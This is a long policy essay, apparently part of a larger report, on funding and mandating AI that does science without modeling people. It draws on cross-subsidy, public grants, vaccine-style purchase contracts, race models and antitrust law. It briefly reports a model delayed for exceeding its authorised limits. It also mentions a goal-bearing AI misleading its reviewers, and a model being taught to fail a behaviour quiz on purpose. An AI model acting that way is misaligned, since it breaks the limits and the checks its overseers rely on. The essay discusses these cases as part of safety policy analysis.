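Bell Labs is the best-known older example of a company paying for open-ended research. From 1925, it was owned jointly by AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly, and AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric. AT&T's local telephone companies paid it a small percentage of their revenue, part of which went to research, while Western Electric paid for developing the equipment it would make. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon, who worked there, published his theory of information the following year.

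Regulators set telephone prices to cover the companies' costs plus a permitted profit. If regulators accepted an extra $100 million of research as a cost, telephone bills rose by about $100 million and AT&T's profit stayed roughly the same. Subscribers could not switch to a cheaper company that did no research. An AI developer that spent an extra $100 million on a science-only system would see its profit fall by the full amount, and its customers could easily leave if it raised prices.

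The government also helped make the results available to others. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, mostly for free, and to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. AT&T therefore had less to lose by sharing a discovery it was not allowed to sell.

The monopoly ended in 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. AT&T kept Bell Labs but had to compete for long-distance calls, and could no longer count on local subscribers to help pay for research. In 1996 it moved most of Bell Labs to Lucent, a new equipment maker whose sales collapsed a few years later. By 2008 Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was withdrawing from basic physics. Bell Labs survived but did much less of the open-ended research that had made it famous.

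Alphabet's dominance in search is the nearest modern equivalent to AT&T's position, but no regulator guarantees Alphabet's profits. Anthropic is further from that position because it is already cutting prices.

### Whether the subsidy would reduce the danger

The main objection to a cross-subsidy is that the parent company would keep building the AI that models people, and would depend on that AI's profits to pay for the safer one. If a restricted system is half as risky as a general assistant at the same work, moving a tenth of the company's most dangerous work to it would cut the total risk from that work by only 5%, while moving four fifths would cut it by 40%.

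Supporters can answer that the company should start with the most dangerous uses. One of these is AI research, in which a system helps design its successors and people have to judge plans they may not fully understand. A restricted system might be able to do some of this research. But this is also the work developers are least willing to slow down. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that Anthropic's main plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. A company that believes this will not give the work to a weaker system unless its rivals do the same.

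A better argument for a cross-subsidy is that people would learn something from it. The maker of a general assistant could run the missing experiment on large models by training one on data about people and another on almost none, then comparing how well they do science. The experiment might cost far less than $1 billion, and even if the company never sold the restricted model, the result would help others decide whether the restriction was worth paying for.

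A science-only AI could also increase the danger by making its parent company's general assistant better or cheaper. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up Gemini's training. Savings like this give the company a reason to keep funding the science-only AI, but they also help the company train the general AI that worries safety researchers.

### Protecting the budget

Even if today's managers want to pay for a science-only AI, their successors may not. Today's managers could protect its budget by giving the money to a separate company, setting up a foundation or writing the commitment into the parent's charter.

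A separate company has its own managers and shareholders, so the parent can't simply move its staff to the general assistant. But it may lose cheap access to the parent's chips, and it will need other investors if the parent stops funding it. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, left to start Discovery Loop, which will use AI for science and engineering. Google said it would invest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Such a company could include not modeling people in its stated purpose, though its investors would have to agree.

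A foundation could hold an endowment that the parent company's later managers couldn't take back. Spending $1 billion a year at a 5% withdrawal rate would require $20 billion. That is about a quarter of the $79.4 billion that Anthropic was due to receive from its share offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic already makes large charitable commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a $2 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter for matching donations. But an endowment that grows by a few percent a year would soon fall behind the leading developers' computing costs, which are rising much faster. If the foundation held shares in the parent instead, its wealth might keep up, but it would depend on the general assistant's success.

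Anthropic's charter gives it unusual freedom to spend money on safety. It is a public benefit corporation, and an independent trust elects four of its seven directors. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders would find it hard to cancel a science project they disliked, but the company's broad purpose, the responsible development of AI, doesn't oblige it to start one.

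Promises without legal force are even weaker. After the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", but he did not reserve any chips or money for a restricted system. OpenAI made a more specific promise in 2023, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

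A stronger charter commitment would reserve a minimum share of the company's computing for the science-only system every year, and an outside auditor would publish how much the system had received. The commitment should be measured in chip-hours rather than dollars, because a fixed sum buys less when chips are scarce. It would also need to bar managers from moving the chips to urgent work on the general assistant, which they will be most tempted to do when demand is high.

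## Paying for it with public and charitable money

Governments and charities can fund a science-only AI that never earns its money back, and they have no general assistants of their own that need the same chips. But the main American and British programmes for AI in science cost far less than a leading system would, and both also support scientists' use of general-purpose AI.

### What the public would be paying for

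A company invests in research only while it expects to earn back each extra dollar. Because most of the benefit goes to others, it invests less than would be best for society, and public money can make up the difference. Let *B* be a project's benefit to society, *F* its training cost and *Y* the developer's income after running costs. The project deserves support if *B* > *F* > *Y*, and the smallest payment that will get it built is *F* − *Y*. The payment achieves nothing if the developer would have built the project anyway.

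This argument supports paying for research, whichever kind of AI does it. If a general assistant can do the same science for less, taxpayers would get more discoveries by buying it. Safety therefore has to justify the extra cost of a science-only AI. Safety is also a spillover, because nobody pays a developer for making a disaster less likely. A catastrophe that destroyed a year of the world's output would cost roughly $100 trillion, so spending $5 billion a year to prevent it would be worthwhile if that cut the yearly risk by one in 20,000. But the money reduces the risk only if people use the science-only AI instead of a more dangerous system.

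On the earlier estimates, a developer that removed its model's ability to model people, and matched Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026, would be $1.1 billion to $8.7 billion short each year before paying salaries. Five billion dollars is a reasonable round figure for that gap.

### Who loses if the project fails

| Instrument | Who bears the cost of failure | What the funder has to specify beforehand |
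|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | A research plan and a budget |
| Public computing | The funder for the chips, the developer for its staff | Who may use the machines, and for what |
| Tax credit | Both | Which spending qualifies |
| Prize | The developer | The result, and how to test it |
| Purchase contract | The developer, if the buyer pays on delivery | The product, quantity and price |
| Advance market commitment | The developer | The price, the most the funder will pay and a minimum standard |

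An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. Unlike an ordinary purchase contract, it is open to any developer that meets the standard.

Tax credits do little for a developer that owes no tax because it is losing money, unless the government pays the credits in cash. A prize pays only once, but a developer has to keep training new models. Purchase contracts can ruin a small supplier. In 2004 the US government agreed to buy 75 million doses of an anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877 million, but cancelled the contract two years later when VaxGen fell behind.

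Public computing suits a science-only AI unusually well because the funder controls the machines, so its inspectors could see what data a developer trains on. Under reading (a), that is most of what they would need to check.

### What the United States has appropriated

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI to speed up research. It is led by the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the $5 billion as commitments by federal agencies, which are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Congress has appropriated much less than $5 billion specifically for the programme.

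The table's budgets for DOE's Office of Science come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The 2027 proposals for Genesis and the industry total come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science, all research, fiscal 2026 | $8.25 billion | Enacted |
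| Its advanced computing programme, fiscal 2026 | $1.12 billion | Enacted, part of the line above |
| First Genesis awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Awarded |
| Call for research teams, March 2026 | $293 million | DOE has chosen teams |
| New AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Requested, rejected by both chambers |
| Genesis work at DOE, fiscal 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Senate draft |
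| Contributions from industry | $2.5 billion | Promised as computing, model access, tokens and other help |

The two rounds of DOE funding come to $613 million, about an eighth of one year's $5 billion gap, and some of that money is spread over three years. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, says most of the money comes out of DOE's regular annual budget, so it isn't new funding. Covering the whole gap would take about 61% of what the Office of Science spends, including on particle accelerators and fusion research.

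DOE is also dividing the money among many teams. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, small teams could expect $500,000 to $750,000 each, and large teams three to five times as much. The largest three-year award would pay for less than three hours of Anthropic's research computing at its first-half rate.

Genesis pays for some systems that would meet the restriction. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) describes GridFM 2.0, which should simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid within 24 hours. This doesn't require modeling anyone's mind. But industry's contributions to Genesis include tokens and access to large general models, and the White House announcement sets no condition on whether the AI can model people. An applicant with a science-only AI could compete for a Genesis grant, but the restriction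 would give it no advantage.

### Britain, Europe and China

The UK Government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) directs up to £137 million to AI for science, out of £2 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030. That is about £34 million a year if spread evenly. UK Government (2025) also announced up to £250 million for free computing, which researchers and start-ups can use to train their own models.

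The strategy supports specialised work, such as measurements of how proteins bind to small molecules for training drug-design models. It also includes a promise to explore ways for British researchers to use general-purpose AI science tools. Its two objectives, national capability and scientific leadership, do not require an AI that does not model people. Britain's free computing might still be the easiest public resource for a science-only developer to use, since a small team could use it to run the missing comparison between restricted and unrestricted models.

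The European Commission started a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. RAISE aims to bring together computing power, data and researchers. Its stated aims do not include keeping models of people out of AI.

China's State Council put science first among the fields in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, but the plan sets no overall budget to compare with these programmes. It also promotes AI in consumer services and government, which are human-facing uses that a science-only AI would exclude.

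### LawZero and the Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is the closest thing to a charity-funded version of the idea. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The $30 million is plenty for early research, but only 0.6% of one year's $5 billion gap.

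Bengio and colleagues describe the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and assigns a probability to each answer. Neither part is supposed to have goals or act in the world. The paper proposes using the system for research and for checking other AI. To check an agent's planned action, the system would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and software would block it if the probability was too high.

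A Scientist AI would know a lot about people. It is meant to treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, whether or not the sentence is true. To explain why a person wrote something false, it needs a theory of what that person believed or wanted. It also has to predict how people will react in order to judge whether an action will hurt them.

Bengio is therefore trying to remove goals from AI, while Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to remove knowledge of people. Bengio's approach loses less income, because a Scientist AI could read the whole scientific literature and the makers of general assistants could buy it as a safety check. But the approach relies on the system having no goals. If training accidentally gives it goals, it will already know enough about its reviewers to mislead them. A donor could reasonably fund both approaches, since they fail in different ways.

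### How donors bought a pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis and kill many young children in poor countries. In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against these bacteria. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme, which opened to manufacturers in 2009.

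The donors wanted 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised a fraction of that supply for ten years could claim the same fraction of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each offered 30 million doses a year at first, which is 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million from the fund. Gavi and the countries paid at most $3.50 a dose. The fund added $3.50 until the manufacturer had used up its share, after about 64 million doses. The manufacturer then had to supply the remaining 236 million or so at no more than $3.50. If Gavi bought all 300 million, the average price would be $4.25.

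A vaccine also had to meet a technical standard, which included protection against particular strains common in poor countries, and countries had to ask for it. Gavi guaranteed to buy only a small part of what each manufacturer promised to supply, so a vaccine that met the standard but that no country asked for would have earned little.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder, economists who have worked on the theory of these commitments, reviewed the results in 2020. By then the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. There was no control group, so they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the worldwide rate about five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. This is decent evidence that the commitment helped, although the two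 vaccines may have differed in other ways.

The scheme is much weaker evidence that such a promise can bring about an invention. Pfizer already sold an earlier pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries, and both companies' new products were in late development when the scheme began. The money mostly encouraged them to build enough capacity. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that the price was too high and that the scheme subsidized two large companies. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only about a decade after the scheme opened. A leading science-only AI is much further from existing products than those vaccines were.

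### A contract for scientific results

A similar contract for AI could work like this:

- A developer qualifies by training a system on the scale of the leading models and passing an inspection of its training data.
- A laboratory submits a problem together with a test, which the AI does not see. The result counts if it passes.
- The laboratory pays $2,000 for each accepted result, which covers the developer's running costs, including failed attempts.
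- The fund adds $5,000, for up to a million accepted results a year over five years.
- The developer then keeps the price at $2,000 for another five years.

The fund would pay at most $5 billion a year, or $25 billion in all. It would pay the full $5 billion only if laboratories bought a million results that year. If they bought 400,000, it would pay $2 billion and the developer would have to find the other $3 billion. OpenAI gave its unreleased mathematical model only about 4,000 problems, so most of the million would have to be routine jobs, such as checking part of a chip or predicting how a molecule binds.

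The laboratory's $2,000 payment, like the countries' requests for vaccine, is evidence that the product is useful. A laboratory is unlikely to spend that much on one more stable crystal that has no use. But if a general assistant solves the same problem for $500, the laboratory will buy that instead. The fund could cut the laboratory's price and pay more itself, but laboratories would then care less about whether the results were useful.

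The contract described so far covers the gap only once the AI is on sale. Suppose the first year of development costs $11.9 billion, earns nothing and has a 50% chance of producing a system that qualifies. The fund would have to offer enough to make that risk worth taking, or the government could pay for half of the computing in advance.

| | Contract alone | Contract plus half of the first year's computing |
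|---|---|---|
| Extra payments needed to cover the first-year risk | $23.8 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Total public cost if the system works | $48.8 billion | $42.9 billion |
| Total public cost if it fails | Nothing | $6.0 billion |
| Average public cost | $24.4 billion | $24.4 billion |

The averages match because the table ignores interest and assumes a developer that doesn't mind risk. Investors would demand more for taking a risk this large, so paying some of the cost in advance would probably be cheaper overall. Sharing the contract among several developers, as the vaccine scheme did, would be expensive, because if two developers each had a $5 billion gap, the fund would have to pay $10 billion a year or leave both short.

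Inspectors would need records from the data centre showing which model did the work, because a proof looks the same whichever AI found it. Otherwise, a developer could secretly send the problems to a general assistant and collect $5,000 for each answer. Inspectors should also try to train the ability to model people back into the system, since O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning quickly undid one method of removing knowledge. A simple quiz about human behaviour would not be enough, because a developer could pass it by teaching its model to answer badly.

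### Vague targets, large suppliers and changes of government

Genesis aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The vaccine donors could count doses, but there is no agreed way to measure progress towards this goal, so nobody could write a contract around it. The lack of a measure also makes the programme hard to budget for. In FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, DOE's chief of staff, Carl Coe, says it has been difficult to define "exactly how much it is we need."

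Large suppliers can influence a programme without winning its grants. Companies lead only 19 of the 278 projects that DOE announced in July, while universities lead 168, according to GovConWire. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and 20 other technology companies were among the first collaborators, and scientists who receive free tokens will get used to the donors' tools. At Anthropic's first-half margins, a developer with spare chips would spend about $15 million to supply tokens that usually sell for $100 million. The same companies would also be the obvious experts to consult on the standard for a contract like the one above, and the requirement to train at the largest scale already favours them.

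Political support can disappear quickly. FedScoop reported in March that Anthropic, one of the first collaborators, was no longer listed on the Genesis website after its dispute with the Department of Defense. The president asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion while promoting Genesis (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In late November, DOE was running on a temporary budget due to expire on 11 December. Britain's programme runs until 2030, past the next general election.

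A developer deciding whether to spend $11.9 billion would want better security than that. The vaccine donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank took on the risk that one of them might not pay. American agencies generally can't promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so Congress would have to set aside the $25 billion at the start. In 2004 it similarly reserved $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments for biological attacks and other such threats, but later Congresses moved part of that money to other purposes.

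## Mandates and agreements, and the incentive to break them

A subsidy has to cover a science-only AI's losses for as long as customers can buy a general assistant instead. If nobody sold general assistants, the developer of a science-only AI would face much weaker competition for technical work and might need no subsidy. Shah thought stopping those sales would take very strong global coordination. Developers could agree to stop, or governments could order them to. Either way, a developer could gain tens of billions of dollars a year by breaking the rule while the others kept it.

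### What each developer would earn

This example assumes two identical developers whose general assistants each earn $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. It also assumes that a third of that comes from technical work that a science-only AI could also do, which is about the middle of the earlier range for a model that has lost its ability to model people. If only one developer breaks the agreement, we assume it wins all the human-facing work and half of its rival's technical customers. The surplus is what remains after the costs of serving customers and selling, at Anthropic's first-half rate of 66 cents in the dollar. It still has to cover research and most salaries.

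| | Revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, if both comply | $23 billion | $15 billion |
| The one that defects alone | $125 billion | $82 billion |
| The one that complies alone | $11 billion | $7 billion |
| Each developer, if both defect | $68 billion | $45 billion |

Let *G* be the gain from defecting, *p* the chance that inspectors detect it and *L* the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will comply for a year if

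*pL* > *G*.

*G* is $82 billion minus $15 billion, or $67 billion. If inspectors catch half of all defectors, the penalty has to exceed $134 billion. Small-scale cheating is harder to deter than the gain suggests, because it is harder to detect. A developer that quietly took a tenth of the human-facing work would gain about $6 billion, and if inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be about $60 billion.

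A government could threaten to close the company. For a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when its shares began trading, a 3.4% chance of detection would deter the full $67 billion defection. But a government might not carry out that threat against a supplier that half the Fortune 500 use.

### When the threat of retaliation works

Companies that deal with each other for years can also punish cheating by retaliating. Members of an ordinary cartel earn more by sticking together, so each loses money if it collapses. Here, both developers earn three times as much surplus if the agreement collapses. The threat to go back to selling general assistants therefore deters cheating only if the developers value the agreement for something other than money.

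Let *v* be what the lower risk of disaster is worth to each developer per year while both comply. Let *C*, *T* and *N* be its yearly surplus if both comply, if it defects alone, and if both defect. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received next year. Suppose inspectors have a chance *p* of catching a defector each year, and both developers sell general assistants for good once they do. Compliance then pays if

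[δ*p* / (1 − δ)] × (*C* + *v* − *N*) ≥ *T* − (*C* + *v*).

The left side is the expected loss in later years, and the right side is the gain from a year of cheating. At a discount rate of 10%, δ/(1 − δ) is 10. *v* then has to be at least $33 billion if inspectors always catch a defector within a year, $36 billion if they catch half, and $49 billion if they catch a tenth. If *v* is zero, the left side is negative and even perfect inspection doesn't deter cheating.

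A developer might well value safety that much. A $2 trillion company with a 1.7% chance each year of losing everything in an AI disaster has an expected loss of about $33 billion a year. The agreement would have to remove at least that much risk, and the developer would have to believe that it did.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises the risk to the racer as well and makes its opponents more likely to race. In the game above, these claims would mean that *v* is large and that a developer's choice affects its rival's.

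### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

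Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. These effects balance when

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who counted at least five leading American laboratories and called their rivalry a blessing. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely in this version of the model.

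More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. Inspectors of an agreement should therefore report whether each developer complies, but reveal as little as possible about how advanced its models are.

The model has one winner and no sales before the win, so we can learn little from it about companies that earn money every year. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that earn profits continuously and choose at each moment how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

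The outcome depends on λ, the danger of racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown to the pace of safety research. If λ is between that limit and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing by both is no longer stable. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because a firm that keeps pace with it then gives up less growth.

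Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't see a rival's new model until it goes on sale, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. In part of the middle range, cooperation lasts only if the delay between building a model and selling it is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead.

Even the claim that a big enough danger deters racing is disputed. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner gains a large advantage, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Fear alone may therefore not hold an agreement together.

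### Why this agreement is unusually hard to keep

It would be easy to detect a developer openly selling a general assistant, but much harder to detect one that trains on ordinary text, gives the model a scientific interface and calls it science-only. Customers would notice that the model wrote good emails and understood vague requests, but they would have no reason to complain. Many would want the ban to fail. A company that uses one assistant for programming, sales and customer service would have to replace it with several tools and more staff, so it would press for exemptions or buy from a country outside the agreement.

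Open-weight general models already exist, and nobody can recall every copy. A ban on new general assistants would leave these models as competitors, and a company could secretly adapt one for far less than it costs to train a leading model. The old models would gradually fall behind, so the ban would weaken this competition but not end it.

Most proposals for monitoring AI rely on chips, because large training runs need thousands of them. Counting chips shows how much computing a developer uses, but not whether it is training on protein structures or on novels. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes one option, "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof that a developer used particular code, data and amounts of computing. Inspectors could compare that record with an approved list of scientific data. That would work for reading (a), which allows no data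 about people. For reading (b), they would also need a reliable test that the developer had removed the ability to model people, and no such test exists yet.

Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could catch some of what the hardware misses. They could see a training run months before its model went on sale, which would shorten the delay that Fudenberg and Koh worry about.

### Whether competition law would allow it

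Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including plain agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could be among those condemned outright. An agreement to stop selling general assistants looks even riskier, since it would indefinitely withdraw a product that people already buy.

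The commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make the agreement work would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made a deal. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

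Other lawyers are more hopeful. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. It also mentions a European case in which carmakers paid about $1 billion in fines after agreeing not to cut emissions below the legal limits. The carmakers were holding back a cleaner technology, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat companies holding back a dangerous one. But it shows that regulators will punish an agreement not to improve a product.

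American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was more open and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that companies could use the department's procedure for reviewing planned collaborations. It also notes that a 2014 policy statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate what they release.

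Critics suspect that the large developers want a cartel. An agreement to give up general assistants would be a strange cartel, because on the figures above it would cut each member's surplus by two thirds. It could still harm newcomers if the members wrote the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write them under an antitrust waiver.

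A statute would avoid most of this. Felstead points out that if the law required every developer to stop, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. A mandate would also bind companies that would never sign an agreement.

### What developers have promised and done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The game above suggests why, since a company loses much less by pausing when no rival is close enough to take its customers.

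In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which is a much smaller request than a slowdown.

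On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Other governments join, with inspections to check compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, joined the call the same day. But Anthropic committed only to the first step, which costs it few sales, and it kept to that position in the S-1 it filed in October. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by then AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators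 for a broad exemption from competition law to allow a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI has given up some income by delaying a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed in internal tests to keep reliably to what it was authorised to do. The delay could be expensive, because new models sell best, as Anthropic's revenue shows. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and a model that exceeded its limits might have driven customers away anyway. This is evidence that a developer will delay a product it considers faulty, but giving up one that works and sells well would be a much greater sacrifice.

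On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so apart from any damage to a company's reputation, *L* is close to zero however good the auditors are. After Anthropic's share sale, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required, which was again a promise about timing. A developer could keep all these promises and still sell a general assistant.

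### Rules that would favour restricted systems

Aguirre wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level ability, unless its makers can show that they can control it. He would make developers of such systems strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm the systems caused even if they had taken care. Developers of systems that are weak, narrow or passive could claim a "safe harbour" and face only the ordinary rules on fault. He would also ban any model that takes more than 10²⁷ calculations to train.

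AlphaFold would do well under these rules because it is expert but narrow. A science-only AI that could plan research across many fields would do less well, because it would be both expert and general. Its developer would have to register it before training and prove its safety before release. If it could also run experiments by itself, it would fall into the same tier as the systems Aguirre most wants to prevent. A general assistant that only answered questions, however, might qualify as passive. The rules don't depend on whether an AI models people, so a government that wanted to favour science-only AI would have to add a safe harbour for it.

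Liability would also have to be very large to change what developers build. In the game, each developer's surplus is $30 billion a year higher when both sell general assistants than when both comply. Expected damages would have to match that difference, as they would with a 1.5% chance each year of paying $2 trillion. Larger damages would do little more to deter a company worth $2 trillion, because it could not pay them. Aguirre therefore adds personal liability for executives and court orders to stop dangerous work, and he accepts that liability cannot replace regulation in the long run.

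The limit on computing might help a science-only developer more. Such a developer has to spend heavily on research mainly because the makers of general assistants do, so it would need to spend less to keep up if the limit applied to everyone. Aguirre also expects developers with a fixed computing budget to use more of it on specialised skills.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter limits. They work at MIRI, where Hubinger and Garrabrant also worked. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that:

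- bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit
- approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴
- allows smaller runs without approval
- keeps any group of more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings
- restricts research that would make AI much more capable or help people evade the checks

The draft would let people go on using existing AI but freeze general assistants at their current level. It would also ban a new science-only AI on the scale of the leading models, though it would leave most specialist models unrestricted. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, far below the lower limit. To turn the draft into a mandate for science-only AI, its signatories would have to let developers exceed the limits if they trained only on approved scientific data. MIRI's researchers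 would probably oppose this exemption, since they want to stop superintelligence of any kind, and Hubinger himself expected the best STEM AI to have aims that conflict with people's.

### Cost, enforcement and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They answer that racing towards superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The strength of that reply depends on the estimate of the risk. In an earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate a worldwide halt as the option with the lowest risk of losing control of AI, but call it difficult to carry out and "not a complete strategy".

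Enforcement has to reach almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A ban on general assistants in one country would fail the same way, but sooner, because foreign companies already sell them.

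Limits on computing also weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit five years from now would match one that needs about 100 times as much computing today. MIRI's researchers would respond by restricting research and lowering the limits, but lower limits would eventually restrict scientific models too. A rule about training data would not weaken in this way, though compliance would be harder to check.

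Aguirre argues that scientists with good tools could achieve nearly everything people want from more general AI. He concedes that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still build more powerful AI once they know how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This is a reasonable argument for delaying systems that don't exist yet, but it is harder to make to people who use ChatGPT every week, because a mandate for science-only AI would take away something they already have.
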